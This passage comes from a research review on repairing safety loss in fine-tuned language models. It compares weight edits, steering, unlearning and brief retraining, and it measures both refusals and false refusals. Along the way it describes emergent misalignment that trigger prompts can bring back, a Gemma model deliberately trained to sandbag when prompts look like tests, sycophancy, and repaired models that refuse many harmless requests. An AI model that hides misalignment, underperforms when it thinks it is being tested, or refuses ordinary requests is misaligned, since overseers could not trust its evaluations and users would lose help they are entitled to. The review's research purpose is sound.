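The return of the behaviour in this test is also limited evidence that the edited models would misbehave in practice. On average, the misaligned answers did not become more likely than the aligned ones at any dose tested. In the separate experiment with sampled answers, only 0.3% of the unedited model's answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.15. Nadaf did not sample answers from the edited models, so how often they would misbehave is unknown. However, the edited model's margin rose at least as fast as the unedited model's, which gives no reason to expect it to be safer at higher doses.

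The evidence on trigger prompts is weaker still. Nadaf gave the third edited model a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected, without adding anything to its activations, and the margin rose. The paper's main text puts this rise above the onset threshold, but the appendix puts it below. The paper lists no result for the unedited model with the same prompt, so we can't tell whether the edit made the trigger less effective. Trigger prompts are still a reasonable concern, because *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues that Nadaf cites, found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context brings it out.

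All these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, and all three edits targeted directions found in the activations. Other parts of the weights look like more promising targets. Nadaf identified eight directions in which the three misaligned models' updates were concentrated. In a new fine-tuning run, these directions accounted for 17.1% of the update to the matrices that write to the residual stream, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nobody has tried editing them after training.

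Blocking those eight directions during training reduced the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The margin for writing bad characters on request fell much further, from 9.31 to 3.50 nats.

Another untried option is to calculate which weights actually control the persona signal. If $h(\theta)$ is the activation at some layer and $u$ is the persona direction, the gradient

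$$\nabla_\theta \langle h(\theta), u\rangle$$

shows how each weight affects the signal, including weights in earlier layers that act on it indirectly. In the two-coordinate example above, this would pick out the 0.5 that the projection missed. Nadaf describes the calculation as cheap but didn't carry it out.

### Removing a direction and steering away from it

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran related experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their persona direction was the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In some tests they projected this direction out of the activations, and in others they steered away from it by subtracting a fixed amount of it. The table gives the share of all answers that were misaligned.

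| Model and training | Intervention | None | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Projected out at run time | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| 32B, LoRA on insecure code | Projected out during training | 4.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 32B, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Steered away during training | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| 7B, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Steered away during training | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

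Projecting the direction out at run time roughly halved misalignment, a somewhat larger effect than Nadaf found. Projecting it out at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

Projecting the direction out during LoRA training also helped, and the benefit remained when Drake and Eberstadt tested the finished model without the projection. The model also kept most of its narrow behaviour, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the model trained with a random direction projected out. The complete loss of trained behaviour that Nadaf found is therefore not inevitable, although the two studies used different training data and measures.

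Steering away from the same kind of direction during training made misalignment worse in all three training runs at each model size. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose a component of 2 along the persona direction fits the data best, and steering subtracts 3. The weights must then learn to produce 5 to reach 2, and they still produce 5 when the steering stops. Projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing a larger one would not improve the fit.

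The experiments don't isolate the cause, because the projection runs used LoRA on insecure code, while the steering runs used full fine-tuning on medical advice. The training method clearly matters. On insecure code, LoRA made 3.4% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning on the same data. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on medical advice would help separate the effect of the operation from the effects of the training method and data.

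In another experiment, they kept only the largest components of the medical model's weight update and measured how much misalignment remained. The misalignment returned gradually as they restored more components, up to 256 per matrix. Because it was spread so widely through the update, a small weight edit that removes only a few directions would probably not eliminate it.

Drake and Eberstadt also show how a test for removal can go wrong in the other direction. They tried to bring misalignment back in a model fully fine-tuned on insecure code by adding the persona direction, and at most 0.25% of its answers were misaligned. This result can't establish that the behaviour was absent, because the instruction-tuned model they used as a positive control didn't respond either. Adding this direction also failed to misalign the original instruct model, but a persona vector built by another method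 made 11.5% of that model's answers misaligned. A test for removal therefore needs a method known to induce the behaviour in a similar model.

A direction that can cause misalignment isn't always useful for repairing it. When Drake and Eberstadt projected that second vector out of the misaligned medical model, 27.3% of its answers were misaligned, no better than before.

### Does repaired safety survive more fine-tuning?

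Further training is the most realistic test of a repair, since many owners fine-tune their models repeatedly. The right comparison is again with the original model, because its safety may also be fragile.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could raise attack success rates from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Their evidence suggests that such fine-tuning suppresses safety without removing it. When they decoded the model's intermediate activations into words, the signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew more. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights, and training on a few safety examples restored refusals.

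This helps explain why small repairs can recover so much safety. It also means that even a perfect repair could be fragile. If fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can make the original model unsafe, it can probably do the same to an exact restoration of that model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides the closest available test of whether a repair lasts. The researchers made models safer by training them against probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They then used LoRA to train four of these models on 400 harmless conversations and scored their answers to 40 harmful prompts, with lower scores being safer. All four lost their added safety. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same kind of training.

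In this experiment, safety added late was much less durable than the safety Llama's developers had built in. The same may be true of repairs that merge in weights from a briefly trained safe model, as SafeMERGE does. Repairs that restore the original model's weights might hold up better, but this is a guess, since the experiment tested neither kind of repair.

A repair can also seem durable because of an artefact in the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then seemed to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths of the answers, the second round could misalign the model again.

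All these repairs involved training. Comparable tests seem to be missing for models repaired by averaging, safety vectors or other weight edits. A simple experiment would be to fine-tune the original and repaired models on the same harmless data and compare their refusal rates at regular intervals. An averaged model might lose its safety sooner than the original because it still contains part of the update that caused the damage. Until someone measures this, an owner who fine-tunes a repaired model again should repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the repair may not have lasted.

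## Which methods do best on the same models, and what do they damage?

Researchers usually test a repair on models they damaged themselves, using their own prompts, judges and versions of rival methods, so results for the same method can differ widely. RESTA, for example, kept most of the gain from LoRA fine-tuning in its developers' tests but less than half of it in tests by SafeMERGE's developers. A fair comparison has to use the same damaged models and tests for every repair.

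### Three kinds of repair on the same models

SafeTune, a library by Seth and colleagues, comes closest to this. (It is unrelated to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an earlier toolkit with a similar purpose.) Seth and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with safety drift in four Llama models. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model, which takes seconds. NPO (negative preference optimization), an unlearning method, trains the fine-tuned model to make a set of harmful answers less likely, and uses a second set of examples to protect the abilities it should keep. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the original model and removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety.

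The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | NPO | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

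Task arithmetic did best on the mathematics model, which had lost hardly any safety. On the other three models, it reversed 74%, 68% and 84% of the fall in refusals, while NPO and SafeGrad raised refusal rates above their original levels on all three.

However, the three methods have different starting points and requirements. SafeGrad starts with the original model instead of repairing the 3B coding model, which refuses 64.5 points less. It also needs the fine-tuning data and hours of computing. NPO needs a collection of harmful answers to train against. Task arithmetic needs a reference model with stronger safety training, which somebody has to make first.

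Each figure also comes from a single run, so the gap between 93.7% and 95.0% means little, though the gap between 68.0% and 99.1% is probably real. Seth and colleagues chose these four cases as illustrations and warn against reading them as a general ranking. Across a wider set of eight model-data pairs, their three best weight repairs scored within 0.3 points of each other. SafeGrad's results don't carry over to other forms of defended fine-tuning, several of which barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families, with refusal rates of 22% or less.

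### More cautious than the original

Nine of the 12 repaired models in the table refuse more harmful prompts than they did before fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered one model's refusal rate from 80.3% to 77.5%, and task arithmetic then raised it to 96.7%.

The excess comes from the safety vector. Seth and colleagues made it by giving the original model further preference training, so it adds safety training that the original never had and doesn't reverse any particular change. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. Fine-tuning had lowered its refusal rate by 2.8, 28.4 and 29.2 points, and task arithmetic raised it by 19.2, 20.9 and 20.0. Task arithmetic seems to raise refusals by about the same amount however much fine-tuning lowered them, although the 3B model gained 54.4 points.

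An owner might well want the extra caution, since the original Llama-3.1-8B answered about a fifth of the harmful prompts. But the model could also become more cautious about harmless prompts. SafeTune includes 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming to test for this, but Seth and colleagues publish no results from them for the repaired models. NPO's 99.1% could therefore mean that the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, or that it refuses almost everything.

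### Refusals of harmless requests

Chhabra and colleagues made the missing kind of measurement for a different set of methods. They tested SPECTRA and five alternatives on the five specialized Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models described earlier. They gave each model 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca before and after applying each method, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to identify the refusals.

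| Method | What it does | Average rise in false refusals (points) | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Adds a refusal direction to the activations on every prompt | 94.0 | 88.9 to 98.5 |
| CAST | Steers only when the prompt meets a learned condition | 61.9 | 55.8 to 65.9 |
| Steer2Edit | Turns a steering vector into weight edits | 20.1 | 17.4 to 22.5 |
| SafeMERGE | Merges selected layers with a safe copy | 15.0 | 11.2 to 19.1 |
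| ROSI | Writes a refusal direction into the weights | 7.5 | 5.7 to 9.5 |
| SPECTRA | Writes in the original's refusal direction, filtered for harmful prompts | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

A model that refuses 94 points more harmless requests is useless, and anyone who saw this would turn the steering down, so the ActAdd figure reflects one bad setting more than activation steering in general. CAST's result is stranger because its condition is meant to leave harmless prompts alone, yet it must have triggered on most of them in these models. Chhabra and colleagues chose SPECTRA's strength separately for each model, and the comparison doesn't include how safe the other methods made the models at these settings. A weaker setting might have given some of those methods a much better balance between safety and refusing harmless requests.

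The SafeMERGE result is the most useful because it covers something missing from the developers' own tests. False refusals rose by 15 points, or roughly one more refusal for every seven ordinary requests. This suggests that part of the improvement in safety came from refusing more requests whether or not they were harmful.

SPECTRA's near-zero figure is good evidence about everyday use, but weaker evidence about a medical or legal assistant. Alpaca's instructions rarely sound dangerous, and a model is more likely to mistakenly refuse a pharmacist's question about lethal doses than a request for a recipe.

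### Lost skills

Some repairs damage abilities unrelated to safety. The worst case in SafeTune's tests was SCRUB, a method designed to make models forget chosen data. It reduced accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems to zero, which a test of refusals alone would have missed. SCRUB has no term that protects other abilities.

Other methods did not cause this damage. On the mathematics model, SafeGrad scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than ordinary fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA matched that gain. Safe LoRA only removes part of the weight update, so the part it removed must have been hurting arithmetic as well as safety.

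Even a good method can badly damage a model at the wrong strength. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, then added a full-strength safety vector meant to increase refusals. The refusal rate instead fell to 13.5%, presumably because the model could no longer answer sensibly. Accuracy on a medical exam fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The table shows the results when they tuned the strength of each repair.

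| Version | HarmBench prompts refused | AdvBench prompts refused | Medical exam | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

SafeMERGE reversed about half of the fall on HarmBench and 72% of the fall on AdvBench, with no loss on the exam. RESTA cost four points on the exam and left the model refusing less of AdvBench than before the repair. Its small gain on HarmBench may be chance. For two refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is about

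$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With HarmBench's 400 prompts and rates of 57.5% and 60.0%, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, more than the 2.5-point gain. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to make a gain this small convincing.

How an owner chooses among repaired models also affects the damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models with several LoRA settings, with and without Safe LoRA, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They picked either the most accurate checkpoint or the one with the fewest harmful answers. The table shows two contrasting cases.

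| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic: accuracy | Harmful answers | Qwen3-8B, science: accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |

The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint repairs the Llama model's safety very well. Choosing the safest checkpoint instead would lower harmful answers by another 0.7 points but reduce accuracy by 18 points, erasing most of what the model had learned. On Qwen3-8B, Safe LoRA reduced accuracy and increased harmful answers whichever checkpoint was used. There was no safety loss to repair in this model, because ordinary fine-tuning had made it slightly safer than the original.

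### Biased lending decisions

A repair can succeed on general tests but fail on the problem the model's owner cares about, as Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant shows. The damage from fine-tuning was mostly in decisions justified by protected attributes, not in general refusals. The researchers repaired the weights, then added steering.

| Version | General harmful prompts refused | Unfair-lending prompts refused | Biased justifications | Decision quality |
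|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Weights repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Weights repaired, with steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The weight repair raised general refusals above their level before fine-tuning but reversed only 14% of the rise in biased justifications. Adding steering increased this to 43%. A runtime filter was also in place, and its separate contribution is unknown. The percentages on unfair lending are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts. If so, the weight repair fixed one answer and steering fixed two more.

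A general safety vector was unlikely to help here, because preference training covers crime and abuse much more than fair-lending law. The original model was already biased in two thirds of its answers, so even restoring its behavior perfectly would have left a system that no bank could use. The owner needed new training or a rule outside the model.

Finding the layers that show the damage evidently isn't enough to decide where to steer. SafeTune's analysis located the problem mainly in the later layers, but strong steering there badly damaged the model's lending decisions. Gentler steering in early layers worked better and slightly improved the decisions.

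### Retraining on one refusal

Weight repairs are attractive mainly because they avoid retraining, so it makes sense to compare them with the shortest retraining that works. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the retraining data to a single example, a question about bypassing security checks with a short refusal as the answer. They trained each damaged model on it for ten passes.

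They selected the example from 256 candidates. Let $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ be the answer probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, and let $\pi_w$ be those of the fine-tuned model after training on candidate $w$. Leaving out a regularization term, they look for the candidate that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, \pi_w\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ft}} \,\|\, \pi_w\big),$$

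where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The repaired model should answer harmful prompts as the original did and task prompts as the fine-tuned model does, which is selective undoing written as a formula.

The table shows results after training on a database-query task, first with clean data and then with 100 harmful examples mixed in. Each cell lists the results for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

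| Model | Task score, clean data | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 / 98.3 / 98.3 | 1.5 / 18.5 / 0.0% | 1.5 / 96.7 / 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8 / 85.6 / 85.4 | 23.6 / 34.5 / 17.0% | 23.6 / 98.2 / 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 12.1 / 27.0 / 9.7% | 12.1 / 99.4 / 10.3% |

These results are better than most weight repairs achieve, with almost no loss in task performance. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on the same task, the single example cut attack success from 15.4% to zero and kept the task score at 99.4, using about a minute of GPU time. Antidote, which deletes weights, left attack success at 10.8% and lowered the task score to 92.5. DirectionAlign, which resets some weights to their original values, reduced attack success to 2.1% with a task score of 96.8, but took 80 minutes. The comparison doesn't include averaging,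 RESTA, SafeMERGE or SPECTRA.

The method also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's online service, which required at least ten examples. It cut attack success from 12.4% to zero. Customers of such services can therefore use retraining, though they can't use the other repairs.

Surprisingly, one refusal repairs much more of the damage than the 250 safety examples that Qi and colleagues mixed into their training data, which left most of it in place. Timing may explain most of this difference, since a refusal that comes last isn't diluted by thousands of other examples. The choice of refusal also matters. On a model that answered 95.2% of harmful prompts after harmful training, general refusals reduced the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%.

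Zhang, He and colleagues explain the effect by the gradient, the direction in which one training example pushes the weights. Twenty directions account for 86% to 95% of its squared size. Part of this follows from arithmetic alone. For an example with $T$ tokens, the gradient for a matrix $W$ is

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, x_t^\top,$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. Each term has rank one, so a short example can only push a matrix in a few directions, whatever it is about. Their other finding is more informative. The directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, with those from the whole set of candidates. Different refusals push the weights in much the same way. Adding just the 20 main directions to the weights, suitably scaled, also restored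 safety, which makes a single refusal enough to compute a weight edit.

The repaired models share a weakness with SafeTune's. Attacks succeeded less often on all of them than on their originals, so the training made them more cautious, but the main experiments don't test whether they refuse harmless requests. General chat quality stayed the same on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that model doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

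### When longer retraining backfires

In *Safety at One Shot*, adding more safety examples lowered task scores without making the models much safer. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar drawback. It used six training methods to make aligned models unsafe, then used the same six to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B safe again, with fewer than 1,000 preference examples.

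Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, generally restored the most safety. It worked less well on models made unsafe with LoRA, and it noticeably lowered Llama's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A related method, ORPO, also trains the model to imitate the better answer word for word. The researchers suspect that imitation teaches the wording of the safe examples more than the preference behind them, which would explain why DPO generalized better than ORPO.

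Of the attempts to make Gemma-2 unsafe, only ORPO had succeeded. When the researchers gave these largely undamaged models safety training anyway, three of the six methods made them answer more harmful prompts. Applying Safe LoRA to Qwen3-8B after the science training had the same effect. It is therefore better to measure the damage before attempting a repair, because an unnecessary repair can make a model less safe.

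The team also alternated harmful and safety training on Llama for five rounds. Each round of safety training tended to leave the model somewhat less safe than the round before, and general ability declined modestly. Harmful training also became less effective over the rounds. A model repaired after every update could gradually decline in the same way, though most updates do far less harm than deliberate misalignment.

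### Benchmarks and judges that disagree

All these comparisons depend on automated scores, and the scores can be badly wrong. One warning sign is SafeTune's medical Llama, which refused 79.5% of HarmBench but just 22.1% of AdvBench, where only standard opening phrases count as refusals. Suppose the model was in fact declining all those requests in other words, and a repair merely brought the standard phrases back. The AdvBench rate would rise to 100%, and the average over seven benchmarks would rise by

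$$\frac{1 - 0.221}{7} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 points, without making the model any safer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two automated judges and 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources to look for problems of this kind. The most serious involved models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Some of these models learned to answer everything with a single letter or word, even a request for help with a crime. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

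A repair can appear to make such a model much safer. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers was 48.7%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 4.5%. If most of the answers counted as harmful were stray letters, the repair mainly got the model to write sentences again. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a rough measure of coherence, beside every safety score. Reading 50 answers would also reveal the problem.

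Refusal and harmlessness also differ. One of their judges scores whether the model complied with the request, and the other scores whether the answer is harmful. A model can comply with a dubious request by giving safe, general information, so the compliance rate was usually higher than the rate of harmful answers. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmful answers became rarer over five passes through Alpaca while compliance became more common. Comparing repairs by refusals would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from counting harmful answers.

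The choice of prompts can reverse a conclusion too. After arithmetic training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. The length of training also matters, because harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and less common later. SafeTune trained every model for one pass, so it may have measured drift near its worst, and repairs that look necessary in its results could be unneeded after longer training.

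### An audit that Safe LoRA failed

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, propose a stricter standard, under which a method counts as a working defence only if it passes four checks. These cover statistical reliability, questions on new subjects, the mechanism the method claims to use, and transfer to a second task.

The researchers tried the checks on a fault they had installed deliberately. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it to sandbag, meaning to do worse on exam questions when the prompt looked like a test than when it looked like ordinary use. They measured the fault as the gap in accuracy between the two situations, which a defence should shrink.

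For the mechanism check, they compute one gradient for the normal task, $v_T$, and another for the installed fault, $v_A$. They then compare how far the weight update $\Delta$ extends along each:

$$\rho = \frac{\left|\langle \Delta, v_A\rangle\right| / \lVert v_A\rVert}{\left|\langle \Delta, v_T\rangle\right| / \lVert v_T\rVert}.$$

A method that specifically removes the fault should give a low ratio. A method that only shrinks the whole update leaves the ratio unchanged, because both projections shrink by the same factor.

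| Check | Safe LoRA's result | Required to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Gap changed by −5.0 points (95% interval −16.0 to 6.3) | Whole interval below zero |
| New subjects | Gap fell by 2.7 points | Fall of more than 4.1 points |
| Mechanism | $\rho = 0.891$ | Below 0.6 |
| Second task | Gap fell by 30.0 points, compared with 2.7 on the first | Difference of at most 6.5 points |

The first two failures are straightforward, since there is no good evidence that Safe LoRA reduced this fault. The mechanism result depends on how Safe LoRA is classified. Konrad and colleagues read its claim to project onto safe directions as a claim to target the fault, but they acknowledge that it would pass as a method that shrinks the update. Still, the ratio is the same to three decimals as for fine-tuning with no defence, so Safe LoRA seems not to have been selective here.

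The fourth failure is misleading, because Safe LoRA failed the transfer check by working far better on the second task, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), than on the first. The check requires similar improvements on both tasks, but most model owners would welcome a 30-point improvement.

The audit covers one small model and a fault very different from safety drift, and Konrad and colleagues limit their verdict accordingly. Safe LoRA's reference directions come from alignment training, which presumably had little to do with recognizing exams. None of the 46 tested combinations passed all four checks, but most of these failures were due to missing data. Only 14 combinations had results for the reliability check, and Safe LoRA was the only one with results for all four checks.

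The reliability check in *Acceptance Cards* used 48 questions, each in 20 wordings. For the best-performing method, a modified training procedure, treating the 960 answers as independent gave a confidence interval 10.4 points wide. Resampling whole questions widened it to 22.7 points, because a model that gets one wording right usually gets the others right too. The method reduced the gap by 15.6 points on those questions but by only 5.2 on 300 questions about new subjects, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 11.9 points. The paper reports this loss beside its four checks but doesn't count it in the verdict, so a method could pass all four and still ruin the model for its intended use.

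Neither SafeTune's table nor the over-refusal comparison includes confidence intervals. Large differences, such as 15.0 points versus 0.2, would surely remain under a stricter analysis, but many of the smaller ones might not.

### Needs, strengths and known damage

Which method to use depends first on the owner's access to the model. Seth and colleagues suggest defended fine-tuning for people who control the training, and steering for people who can access the model's activations as it runs but can't change its weights. For people with an editable checkpoint and suitable reference models, they suggest a quick weight repair, followed by Safe LoRA or NPO if that isn't enough. They haven't tested this advice on models whose training history is unknown. The table also lists the damage to check for. Its figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

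| Method family | What it needs | Main strength | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the original | Original model; prompts to choose the mixing weight | No training; often keeps or improves task scores | Can leave half the drift in place; shrinks wanted changes too |
| Safety vector (task arithmetic, RESTA) | Two reference checkpoints, often specially trained | Takes seconds; reversed 68% to 84% of severe drift in SafeTune | Adds caution the original lacked; full strength ruined a clinical model |
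| Safe LoRA | Pretrained and original models | No data or training | Safest setting cost 18 points of arithmetic; can make an undamaged model less safe |
| SafeMERGE | The same models; a copy trained on safe replies | Best balance on SafeTune's clinical model | 15 points more false refusals |
| Deleting weights (Antidote) | Harmful examples | Doesn't need the original model | Cut arithmetic accuracy by a quarter; little gain in safety |
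| Original refusal direction (SPECTRA) | Original model; harmful and harmless prompts | Almost no rise in false refusals | Little effect on some attacks; up to 5 points lost on a general test |
| Activation steering | Access to activations at run time; contrasting prompts | Owner can switch it off; can add to a weight repair | Up to 94 points more false refusals at a poor setting; 3 to 16 points lost on a broad exam |
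| Brief retraining on refusals | Ability to train; one to ten examples | Removed drift in about a minute; works through an online service | Added caution; more examples cost task skill; repeated rounds wear the model down |
| Unlearning (NPO, SCRUB) | Ability to train; examples to forget and to keep | NPO gave the highest refusal rates after severe drift | SCRUB reduced arithmetic to zero; NPO's over-refusal unknown |
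| Defended fine-tuning (SafeGrad) | Original model; the full training data | Refusal rates of 89% or more in all four cases | Hours of training; several similar methods barely helped |
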